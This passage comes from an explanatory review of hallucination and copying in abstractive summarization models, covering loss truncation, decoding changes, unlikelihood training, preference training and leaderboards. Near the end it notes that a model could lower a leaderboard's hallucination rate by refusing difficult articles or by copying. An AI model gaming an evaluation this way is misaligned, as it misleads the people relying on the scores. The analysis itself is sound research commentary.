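Filtering halved the rate of unsupported terms but slightly reduced the useful content. Rewriting lowered the rate further and kept more of the useful content. The less abstractive rewriting also produced a more faithful model than copied sentences did, so copying can't be the only reason rewriting works.

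These comparisons don't control for how much the summarizers copy, but a test by Adams and colleagues does. They used the rewriting model to edit finished summaries and grouped the sentences by coverage. Among sentences with similar coverage, an entailment model accepted the edited ones more often, though the advantage shrank where nearly all the words came from the notes.

A clinician also rated ten summaries from each of three models on a scale of 1 to 5. Consistency with the notes averaged 1.5 for the model trained on the original references, 3.2 for the one trained on filtered references and 3.5 for the one trained on the more abstractive rewrites. Filtering lowered fluency from 3.9 to 3.3, probably because the model had fewer examples to learn from, while fluency with rewriting was 4.0. But rewriting lowered coherence from 3.5 to 2.7. The method changes each sentence without regard to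 its place in the summary, which would matter less for XSum's one-sentence references.

### Skipping what the model can't predict

Filtering and rewriting both need a way to recognize unsupported content. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, used the model's loss for this. They read 300 headlines from Gigaword and found that 35% contained facts missing from the sentence the model receives. For example, the headline "Microsoft Makes Long-Awaited Software Upgrade Available to Businesses Thursday" goes with a sentence that doesn't mention Thursday. Headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others.

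Ordinary training gives such headlines a lot of influence because −log P has no upper limit as P approaches zero. Suppose a model reproduces 90% of the journalists' headlines perfectly but gives the other 10% a probability of zero. Its average loss is infinite, yet even an ideal judge, shown a headline equally likely to come from the model or the journalists, would identify the source correctly only 55% of the time. If the missing 10% are the faulty headlines, we want this model, but the ordinary loss rules it out.

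Loss truncation avoids this problem in three steps:

1. Train the model on all the data with the ordinary loss. Early in training, the losses are too uninformative to identify faulty references.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples, and find the cutoff that a chosen share of them exceeds.
3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for every example above the cutoff, so that the model learns nothing from it. Update the cutoff every 10,000 examples.

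For Gigaword, Kang and Hashimoto had the model skip 60% of the headlines, many more than the 35% with new facts. They then asked people to rate how much of the information in each headline was in the article. The average score was 3.79 with loss truncation, 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search and 3.63 for the journalists' headlines.

The comparison gave the new method an advantage, though. The researchers had the truncated model generate many headlines and picked one at random from the most probable tenth, but they didn't do this with the ordinary model. The higher score could therefore come from the training, the selection or both. It could also come from copying, which they did not measure.

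Goyal and colleagues tried the same idea on XSum. They trained BART normally for 5,000 steps, then for another 5,000 steps skipped the half of the summaries with the highest average loss. By their automatic classifier, the model was no more faithful than one trained normally. They suspect that a summary's average loss can stay low despite errors, because an unfaithful summary may have only three or four wrong words out of 20.

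Suppose a 20-word summary has 16 supported words with a loss of 1 each and four unsupported words with a loss of 4 each. Its average loss is (16 × 1 + 4 × 4) ÷ 20 = 1.6. A faithful summary with unusual phrasing might have a loss of 1.7 for every word. A cutoff between 1.6 and 1.7 would remove the faithful summary and keep the one with unsupported words.

XSum also has too many faulty references for this approach. If 77% of them contain unsupported content, skipping half would leave at least 54% of the rest faulty, even if every skipped reference were faulty.

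Goyal and colleagues therefore applied the cutoff to single words. After the first 5,000 steps, they ignored every word whose loss was in the upper half of recent losses. In "Bristol flanker Jack Lam", the model kept learning to write "Lam" but stopped learning to write "Jack". It still used "Jack" as input when predicting the words after it.

This version did reduce errors on XSum, while new wording and ROUGE stayed about the same. It therefore seems to pass the test, although a classifier rather than people counted the errors. A classifier's bias toward copied text is unlikely to explain the gain, because the model didn't copy noticeably more.

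The opposite change, ignoring the words with the *lowest* loss, reduced BART's copying on CNN/DailyMail. For an article about a ferry accident in Myanmar, ordinary BART copied most of its summary, including "Fatal ferry disasters are nothing new to the region". The retrained model began with "At least 21 dead after ferry capsizes near Sittwe", which the article supports in different words. Goyal and colleagues evaluated this model's wording but not its accuracy, so the new wording may have made its summaries less faithful.

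The XSum version of the method discards hard-to-predict words as likely inventions, while the CNN/DailyMail version concentrates on them as likely rewording. Good paraphrases and unsupported details can both have high loss, so the researcher has to know which is more common in the dataset.

Loss truncation also failed on the hospital notes, where the share of unsupported medical terms fell only from 36.8% to 36.3%. Ignoring the loss on the unsupported terms themselves reduced the share to 33.8%. Adams and colleagues suggest that a model trained first on all the references learns to hallucinate and doesn't unlearn it later.

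### Choosing among several summaries

A model may be able to write a faithful summary in new words even when it outputs a different one. Ladhak and colleagues built a selector to choose among summaries from the four BART models behind their trade-off curve. They retrained the FactCC detector on human ratings of these summaries in ten rounds, each time holding back a tenth of the data for it to score. The selector then picked the summary with the most new wording from those that scored above a cutoff.

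One WikiHow passage advises people with diarrhea to drink plenty of water and perhaps a sports drink. The ordinary model wrote, "Drink plenty of water to stay hydrated." The selector chose "Drink plenty of fluids to stay hydrated", which is more abstractive and describes the advice better.

The next table compares the selector with other methods. "Supported words only" is a model trained only on the reference words that the DAE detector accepted. The "against curve" columns give the difference in percentage points from a plain model with the same coverage, estimated by drawing straight lines between the points of the trade-off curve. For WikiHow, the curve uses the corrected labels.

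| | Gigaword, coverage (%) | Gigaword, faithful (%) | Gigaword, against curve | WikiHow, coverage (%) | WikiHow, faithful (%) | WikiHow, against curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.12 | 83.33 | −3.8 | 82.76 | 86.94 | −1.2 |
| Loss truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 | −0.6 | 84.93 | 87.84 | −0.9 |
| Supported words only | 78.23 | 86.33 | −1.2 | 84.15 | 88.83 | +0.3 |
| Selector | 64.58 | 84.17 | +2.5 | 78.67 | 87.84 | +1.2 |
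| Selector, stricter cutoff | 79.92 | 88.00 | +0.1 | 84.72 | 89.19 | +0.5 |

On both WikiHow and Gigaword, the selector was above the curve and loss truncation on whole summaries was below it. On Gigaword, the selector's coverage was 11.5 points lower than the ordinary model's, which means it reworded more, but it was about as faithful, with a difference of only five ratings out of 600.

On Gigaword, the plain model trained on the most extractive quarter of the data was more faithful than any method in the table, so it is a better choice than the selector for a reader who cares only about accuracy.

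The selector's advantage is also small for a sample of 200 articles, where a result could easily be off by two points. It is somewhat more convincing because it appears on both datasets and at several cutoffs, although the different cutoffs were tested on the same articles.

A better selector could improve the results. The earlier selection by human ratings showed that the four models usually produced at least one good summary, but the detector often failed to recognize it. The method also requires running four models and collecting human ratings to train the detector.

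### Changing how the model picks words

Some researchers leave the trained model alone and change only the decoding. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, suspected that an uncertain model chooses words that are common in its training data. Using the annotations by Maynez and colleagues, they found that a model's entropy was higher on average at the first word of a hallucination than at supported words (3.11 versus 2.39 in one of their two models).

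Their method gives each possible next word w this score:

score(w) = log P(w | article, previous words) − λ log P(w | previous words)

The second probability comes from a separate language model that doesn't receive the article. Subtracting it penalizes words that would be likely whatever the article was about, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method applies the penalty only when the summarizer's entropy is above a threshold.

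In one XSum article, a man who had been drinking drove into a motorcyclist and killed him. BART's summary begins "A man has been jailed" with ordinary decoding and "A drink-driver has been jailed" with the new method. Suppose that after "A", the summarizer gives "man" a probability of 0.10 and "drink" 0.08, while the model without the article gives them 0.20 and 0.02. If λ is 0.5, the penalty amounts to dividing the first model's probability by the square root of the second's. "Man" then scores 0.10 ÷ √0.20 = 0.22 and "drink" scores 0.08 ÷ √0.02 = 0.57, so the new method picks "drink".

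The measured benefit was tiny. For BART, one automatic faithfulness score rose from 0.126 to 0.128, while FactCC fell from 0.232 to 0.227. ROUGE-L didn't change, and the study included no human evaluation. A weaker model in the same study still made serious errors with the new decoding, such as reporting the motorcyclist's death as the death of "a couple" in a car.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, repeated the experiment on XSum with AlignScore, another automatic detector. They measured a score of 60.02 with beam search and 60.09 with the method of van der Poel and colleagues. They then gave the separate language model three keywords from the article, so that the penalty applied to words typical of the article's subject. This raised the score to 60.78, but they still found errors in 46%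 of the 500 resulting summaries they checked.

The same study shows that a method can easily raise such a score without summarizing well. A random sentence from the article scored 97.64. FactPEG, a model trained for faithfulness, scored 68.70, but it summarized one story about a fall in Bitcoin's price as "The crypto-currency, Bitcoin." A model can avoid errors by omitting information as well as by copying, so comparing faithfulness at the same coverage isn't enough if one summary contains much less information.

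*BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) deliberately increases copying in large language models that haven't been fine-tuned for summarization. Before the model generates each word, the method looks up the previous word in the article and adds a bonus, α, to the score of every word that follows it there. This promotes the article's own bigrams. The method doesn't apply the bonus when the model's first choice is to end the summary.

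For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, α is 3. A model's raw scores are on a logarithmic scale, so adding 3 makes the promoted words about 20 times (e³) as likely relative to the others. Suppose Llama is summarizing the library article and has written "The council will". If it gives "restore" a probability of 0.6 and "reopen" 0.1, the bonus raises "reopen" to a relative weight of 2.0, making it more likely than "restore".

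The bonus can't prevent every error. "Marston" and "May" both follow "in" in the article, so they get the same bonus when the model has just written "in". A model could still write that the fire happened in May, even though May is the month of the reopening.

Iyer and Caragea had people compare Llama's summaries of 50 articles with and without the bonus. The summary with the bonus was more faithful for nine articles (18%) and less faithful for four (8%), and the other 37 (74%) were ties. The raters found no difference in readability and almost none in informativeness. Iyer and Caragea call the gain in faithfulness significant, but if the bonus had no effect, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about 27% of the time.

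The effect on wording was much larger. *Novel-unigram recall* is the share of the new words in a reference that the generated summary also uses. On CNN/DailyMail, Llama's recall fell from 4.0% to 2.0%. Precision, the share of the generated summary's new words that are in the reference, hardly changed, at 4.8% without the bonus and 4.9% with it. Since recall halved while precision stayed about the same, the summaries must have contained about half as many new words.

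Iyer and Caragea acknowledge trading some abstraction for faithfulness. They also report better automatic scores, but these partly measure copying. ROUGE-2 on CNN/DailyMail rose from 16.99 to 18.12, which is expected because the method promotes article bigrams and almost half of the reference bigrams come from the article. Without a comparison to a plain model that copies equally often, there is no evidence that the method passes the test.

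### Training on marked errors

The reference summaries can be left out of training. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarize articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, as well as chat conversations from another dataset. GPT-4o, a larger model, then marked the words in each summary that the source didn't support. It marked no errors in 64,219 summaries and at least one in 47,678.

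The largest of the four, Llama 3.1 8B, had errors marked in 17% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries and 25% of its XSum summaries. In those summaries, the errors covered only 8% and 12% of the words, so rejecting whole summaries would discard mostly good text.

The researchers compared three ways to learn from the errors, each combined with training on the faithful summaries:

- *Gradient ascent* reverses the usual loss for the marked words, so that training lowers their probability P.
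- *Unlikelihood training* uses the loss −log(1 − P) for the marked words.
- *Task vector negation* fine-tunes one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds part of the first copy's changes to the original model and subtracts part of the second's.

Unlikelihood training was the most stable method. Its loss for a word marked as an error is 2.30 when the model gives that word a probability of 0.9, but only 0.01 when the probability is 0.01, so lowering the probability further barely reduces the loss. With gradient ascent, the reversed loss keeps falling without limit as the probability approaches zero. When the researchers gave the marked errors more weight, the models trained with gradient ascent stopped writing coherent text.

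In one conversation, Pam asks Robert to pick up balloons, and he tells her to text him the store's address. A model trained only on faithful summaries wrote that Robert would help "by providing the address". After unlikelihood training, it correctly wrote that he "requested the store's address". The word "requested" does not appear in the conversation, so the correction didn't depend on copying.

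The next table gives results for the smallest and largest models on news articles. The scores are ratings of faithfulness by GPT-4o, with a maximum of 5:

| Training | CNN/DailyMail, Llama 3.2 1B | CNN/DailyMail, Llama 3.1 8B | XSum, Llama 3.2 1B | XSum, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries only | 4.139 | 4.733 | 3.875 | 4.585 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.171 | 4.737 | 3.838 | 4.632 |
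| Unlikelihood training | 4.306 | 4.796 | 4.100 | 4.702 |
| Task vector negation | 4.084 | 4.785 | 3.741 | 4.686 |

Unlikelihood training improved every score, more for the smaller model than for the larger one. GPT-4o both marked the training errors and rated the results, so the models may have learned to avoid only the errors GPT-4o detects. AlignScore also rose, from 0.900 to 0.915 for the larger model on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.906 to 0.919 on XSum. This is some independent support for the improvement, but AlignScore gives copied sentences very high scores, and Huang and colleagues did not measure how much the models copied.

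## Do these effects persist in large language models?

The effects persist in large language models, but they are weaker. Most summaries now come from general-purpose models that follow a written instruction, or *prompt*, such as "Summarize the above article in three sentences". Users don't fine-tune these models on CNN/DailyMail or XSum, so the journalists' summaries no longer directly set the models' style. The models still copy more than human writers do, and they add more unsupported details when the prompt contains XSum summaries as examples.

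### From fine-tuning to prompting

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared three models on 100 CNN stories and 100 BBC stories from that year. One was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with *instruction tuning*, further training to carry out many kinds of written request. Another was BRIO, with a separate version fine-tuned on each dataset. The last, T0, also follows prompts, but its training covered many tasks, including summarizing articles from both datasets. GPT-3 was prompted to summarize each CNN story in three sentences and each BBC story in one.

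| Novel n-grams (%) | CNN stories, unigrams | CNN stories, bigrams | BBC stories, unigrams | BBC stories, bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 12.1 | 36.2 | 24.6 | 61.2 |
| T0 | 16.4 | 45.2 | 26.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-3 | 16.3 | 40.7 | 16.4 | 42.3 |

The share of new words in BRIO's summaries was twice as high for BBC stories as for CNN stories, consistent with the datasets its two versions were trained on. GPT-3's share was nearly the same for both. T0's summaries followed the datasets' styles almost as closely as BRIO's did, so a model can pick up these styles even when the datasets are only part of a broad training mix.

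Three readers compared the summaries of each story and chose the best and the worst. By majority vote, GPT-3 was among the best for 58% of the CNN stories and 57% of the BBC stories, compared with 36% and 20% for BRIO. BRIO was among the worst for 56% of the BBC stories, and readers often said this was because its summaries contained misleading or incorrect information. But readers often disagreed, and all three chose GPT-3 as best for fewer than 30% of the stories.

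Another problem was that BRIO's XSum version had been trained only on articles without their first sentences. As a result, for about 30% of the complete BBC stories it produced very poor output, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". Goyal and colleagues replaced these outputs with other candidates from the beam search, or removed the story's first sentence and ran the model again, so the readers saw better summaries than BRIO had first produced.

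ROUGE gave the opposite ranking. On the original XSum test set, BRIO scored 49.7 on ROUGE-1 and GPT-3 scored 28.8, slightly less than the best single sentence of the article would score. On CNN stories, BRIO scored 38.5 and GPT-3 scored 31.9. GPT-3 had not learned to imitate the references, so it lost points for choosing different words and for leaving out details that were in the references but not in the article.

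### What readers think of the reference summaries

Readers often rate the journalists' summaries below the models'. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) used 100 articles from each dataset and had three people judge whether each summary was faithful and score its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. In the table, "Instruct Davinci" is GPT-3 with instruction tuning, and "GPT-3" is the model without it. The examples are articles with their reference summaries, which the researchers placed in the prompt.

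| | CNN/DailyMail, faithful (%) | CNN/DailyMail, coherence | CNN/DailyMail, relevance | XSum, faithful (%) | XSum, coherence | XSum, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus, fine-tuned | 97 | 3.93 | 4.38 | 57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 76 | 2.65 | 3.50 | 80 | 2.78 | 3.52 |
| GPT-3, five examples | 99 | 3.95 | 4.34 | 69 | 4.69 | 4.03 |
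| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Instruct Davinci, five examples | 98 | 4.13 | 4.49 | 77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |

XSum's reference summaries scored low on faithfulness and relevance. CNN/DailyMail's scored low on coherence because they are separate bullet points joined into a paragraph. In one example, about an expensive handbag, the brand name Hermes doesn't appear until the last sentence.

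An earlier study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), found that readers rated even the first three sentences of CNN/DailyMail articles higher than the reference summaries. The average quality scores were 6.23 and 5.54 out of 7. Part of the difference comes from length, since the opening sentences are about 50% longer. Adjusting for length lowers their score to 5.68, which is still slightly higher than the references' score.

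The researchers suspected a mistake and checked the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which readers had preferred the opening sentences by at least three points. In 13 of them, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that people had seen the headline. In 10, the reference contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the readers' judgments were reasonable.

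The journalists were not writing for someone who had only the summary, so these ratings don't show that people summarize badly. Zhang and colleagues paid six freelance writers to summarize 50 complete articles from each dataset in about 50 words. Readers judged 93% of a sample of these summaries faithful. Another group compared the writers' summaries with Instruct Davinci's summaries of the same length and preferred each equally often.

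### Where the datasets still shape a model

The table above also shows the effect that McKeown reported, in which models become less faithful when the prompt includes XSum examples, even without fine-tuning. With five XSum examples in the prompt, Instruct Davinci's faithfulness fell from 97% to 77%, although coherence rose. All five models tested on XSum both with and without examples were less faithful with them, and the three instruction-tuned models lost 11 to 20 points. On CNN/DailyMail, those three lost no more than 4 points.

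The contrast is clearer in GPT-3 without instruction tuning. Adding examples to the prompt raised its faithfulness from 76% to 99% on CNN/DailyMail but lowered it from 80% to 69% on XSum. Without examples, the model often failed to follow the instruction, so the examples from both datasets probably taught it what a summary is. The XSum examples also seem to have taught it to add details that are not in the article.

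The experiment may exaggerate the effect of typical XSum examples. To fit five examples into the prompt, the researchers chose articles of only 50 to 150 *tokens* (words or parts of words). Such short articles may support even less of their summaries than typical XSum articles do.

Smaller models fine-tuned on either dataset learn the same way BART and Pegasus do, so the earlier findings apply to them directly. Many developers now use *distillation* instead, which trains a small model on summaries written by a larger one. Because the usual loss rewards the small model for reproducing those summaries, it should learn to copy as much as the larger model does, and to add details if the larger model tends to. A large model prompted without examples would be a better teacher than XSum's references, but one prompted with XSum examples could teach the small model to add details as those references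 do.

### Preference training can reward copying

Many language models also learn from people's preferences between different answers, which avoids the problem of imitating faulty references. But it can create a new reason to copy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this method on CNN/DailyMail and on TL;DR, a collection of posts from the website Reddit with their authors' own short summaries. They started from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and trained it in three steps:

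1. People read four summaries of the same text and chose the best. The researchers collected about 60,000 such choices for each dataset.
2. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to give each summary a score r that predicted these choices. The predicted probability of choosing a summary is its eʳ divided by the sum of eʳ for all four.
3. *Reinforcement learning* adjusted GPT-2 to write summaries with higher scores. A penalty kept it from moving too far from its original behavior.

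The quantity to maximize in the third step was:

R = r − β log(π ÷ ρ)

Here π is the probability the adjusted model gives the summary, ρ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The resulting model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/DailyMail, although it has no pointer or other copying component. The people judging the summaries were told to penalize inaccurate and repetitive summaries but not copied ones, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model and found 29 of the copying model's CNN/DailyMail summaries accurate, compared with 19 for a model fine-tuned on the references.

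A small preference is enough to produce this much copying. Suppose copied summaries are accurate 29 times out of 30 and reworded ones 19 times out of 30. People compare one of each, choose the accurate summary if only one is accurate, and otherwise choose at random. They will then choose the copied summary with probability ½ + ½ × (29/30 − 19/30), or two-thirds, even though they don't care about copying itself.

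If the reward model can recognize copying but not accuracy, it will learn that copied summaries are twice as likely to win and score them higher by log 2. The model that maximizes R gives each summary a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r ÷ β), and β was 0.1 for CNN/DailyMail. The extra log 2 therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A model that copied 10% of the time before training would copy 99% of the time after it. This shows how optimization can turn a two-to-one preference into almost constant copying, although the calculation ignores the rescaling of the scores and real training only approaches the maximum.

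People may have favored copies for reasons besides accuracy. They preferred the model's summaries to the references 84% of the time on CNN/DailyMail and 96% on TL;DR. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some people looked for copied text as a quick way to check a summary, and that the researchers didn't notice this during the project.

When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the references before the preference training, it copied whole sentences only 30% of the time on CNN/DailyMail and 6% on TL;DR. But its accuracy was much lower, at 20 out of 30 and 11 out of 30 respectively. It often swapped names or joined sentences wrongly.

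Stiennon and colleagues continued this work with larger models and closer supervision. They trained the people who made the comparisons, answered their questions in a shared chat room and collected the choices in large batches, so that they could check the quality before using them. They trained on TL;DR and then tested the models on CNN/DailyMail articles. To measure copying, they divided the longest common subsequence of bigrams by the number of bigrams in the summary. The reference summaries scored 36.8%, and all the models scored higher:

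| Copied bigrams in summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles (%) | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| Fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail | 66.0 | – |
| Fine-tuned on TL;DR | 59.5 | 56.9 |
| Fine-tuned on TL;DR, then preference training | 64.8 | 51.2 |

Preference training slightly reduced copying in the larger model but raised it in the smaller one. Both changes were far smaller than in the 2019 experiment. Better supervision may explain this, but these models had also been trained on TL;DR's reference summaries first, and training on references first limited copying in the earlier study too.

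The table also shows that models don't need CNN/DailyMail to learn copying. The smaller pretrained model, given only example summaries in its prompt, copied more than the version fine-tuned on the dataset. Fine-tuning reduced copying, but the model still copied more than the journalists did.

### How much do newer models copy?

Instruct Davinci copied longer passages than CNN/DailyMail's journalists did. Zhang and colleagues measured a density of 12.1 in its 50-word summaries, while the density of CNN/DailyMail's references is about 3.5. They measured a coverage of 0.92 for the model and 0.81 for the freelance writers, whose summaries had a density of only 2.07 even though nobody had told them to avoid the article's wording.

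Readers did not necessarily mind the copying. One freelancer, who copied little in their own summaries (a density of 2.5), preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. If people accept copying in the summaries they read, even though they reword when writing their own, training a model on readers' choices would do little to encourage rewording.

More recent models also reword less than people, though some use plenty of new words. *Not too long do read* compares five open-weight models with researchers who had summarized other scientists' papers in a sentence or so. The models read 35,621 abstracts, with five human-written examples in the prompt:

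| | Novel unigrams (%) | Novel bigrams (%) | Novel trigrams (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 46.1 | 86.3 | 95.1 |
| Llama 4 | 39.9 | 81.6 | 92.7 |
| gpt-oss | 39.2 | 80.9 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3 | 37.7 | 80.7 | 92.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.4 | 77.1 | 90.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.5 | 73.8 | 87.9 |

These rates are close to those of XSum's references, so the models were not copying long passages as the pointer-generator did. However, the abstracts average only 192 words, so a summary has fewer words to match than it would with a news article. Most of the models also wrote much longer summaries than the researchers did. The study did not measure faithfulness, so the additional new wording could be accurate paraphrase or invention.

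In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) measured wording and faithfulness on eight datasets, including CNN/DailyMail but not XSum. They tested GPT-4.1 with several prompting methods, and three reasoning models (o1, o3 and GPT-5), which work through a problem internally before they answer. GPT-5 had the highest average faithfulness according to two automatic detectors, and the reasoning models' summaries copied relatively heavily from the source text. Prompting methods that produced more new wording tended to produce less faithful summaries.

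Detectors that favor copied text could produce part of this pattern, but people also rated GPT-5 the most faithful of five systems, at 4.42 out of 5. Starting from extracted sentences doesn't guarantee an accurate summary. The lowest score, 3.98, went to a method in which GPT-4.1 first selected important sentences and then wrote a summary from them and the article. One of its summaries, about cutting vegetables into thin sticks, left out the final cutting step.

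More reasoning did not reliably improve faithfulness either. On the three datasets where Yuan and Zhang varied GPT-5's reasoning effort, faithfulness scores fell as the effort rose. They suggest that the model starts to fill gaps with information that isn't in the source. On CNN/DailyMail, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored better on faithfulness with a moderate amount of reasoning than with none or a large amount.

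Another experiment changed the models by *pruning* them, which means setting some of their parameters to zero so that they need less computing power. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) removed half of the parameters from five models and tested them on five datasets, three of which are parts of CNN/DailyMail. Automatic scores showed a lower risk of hallucination after pruning in almost every comparison.

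People then compared the summaries that two of the models wrote of 100 news articles before and after pruning. For Llama-2 7B, they found more hallucination in the original model's summary for 31 articles and in the pruned model's summary for 14. For Mistral 7B, the numbers were 12 and 10, too close to show a difference. But the pruned Llama-2 left out more of the important information for 18 articles, compared with 5 for the original, and it repeated itself more often.

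Chrysostomou and colleagues think pruning removes some of a model's stored knowledge and makes it depend more on the article. Summaries from models with half their parameters removed shared more wording with their sources, and greater overlap generally went with lower hallucination risk. But copying can't fully explain the effect, because removing up to 30% of the Llama-2 models' parameters reduced both overlap with the article and the risk of hallucination.

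### Do current leaderboards measure copying?

Vectara, which sells hallucination detection software, runs the best-known public ranking of hallucination in summaries, but the ranking doesn't report how much the models copy. Vectara asks each model to summarize more than 7,700 private articles on subjects such as law, medicine and sport, using only the information in each article and keeping the summary under 20% of the article's length. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and those below 0.5 count as hallucinated.

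In the first results from this test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* lists the leaderboard's figures for newer models as of May 2026, including 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. More capable models therefore don't always score better.

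GPT-5's result doesn't contradict Yuan and Zhang's study, because they compared GPT-5 only with other OpenAI models. Vectara's articles are also harder than typical news stories. Some are technical manuals, and the longest have about 32,000 tokens.

The leaderboard also reports average summary length and how often each model produces a summary. The second figure matters because a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing to summarize difficult articles. It could also lower the rate by copying, and without coverage, density or a similar measure, we can't tell whether the top models paraphrase better or just less often.

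### Are the two datasets still useful tests?

Neither dataset's references are a good standard for judging today's models. Zhang and colleagues ranked their systems by ROUGE-L and by human ratings and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. On CNN/DailyMail, tau was 0.72 for relevance and 0.54 for faithfulness, so the rankings partly agreed, although ROUGE-L was biased toward fine-tuned models over prompted ones. On XSum, tau was −0.27 for faithfulness, so systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be rated less faithful. When the researchers used the freelancers' summaries as references instead, the correlation on XSum became positive.

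CNN/DailyMail's articles remain useful for testing summarizers if people or a good detector compare each summary with the article instead of the reference summary. XSum's articles can also be used this way, but a realistic test should restore their first sentences. Goyal and colleagues consider XSum largely unsuitable for training models that will summarize complete articles. Both datasets also remain useful for testing detectors, since researchers have labeled many errors in summaries of their articles.

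The remaining risk is that a model has seen the test articles and their summaries in training. Both datasets have been public for years, and the original stories are on the web. For this reason, Goyal and colleagues collected new stories for their reader study, although they saw no obvious difference between GPT-3's performance on these and on older stories.

The risk is a particular problem on XSum. A model could write "2016" in its summary of the BBC's Goldsmith story because it memorized the missing sentence during training. That would not show how the model summarizes articles outside its training data, so new or private articles make a better test.
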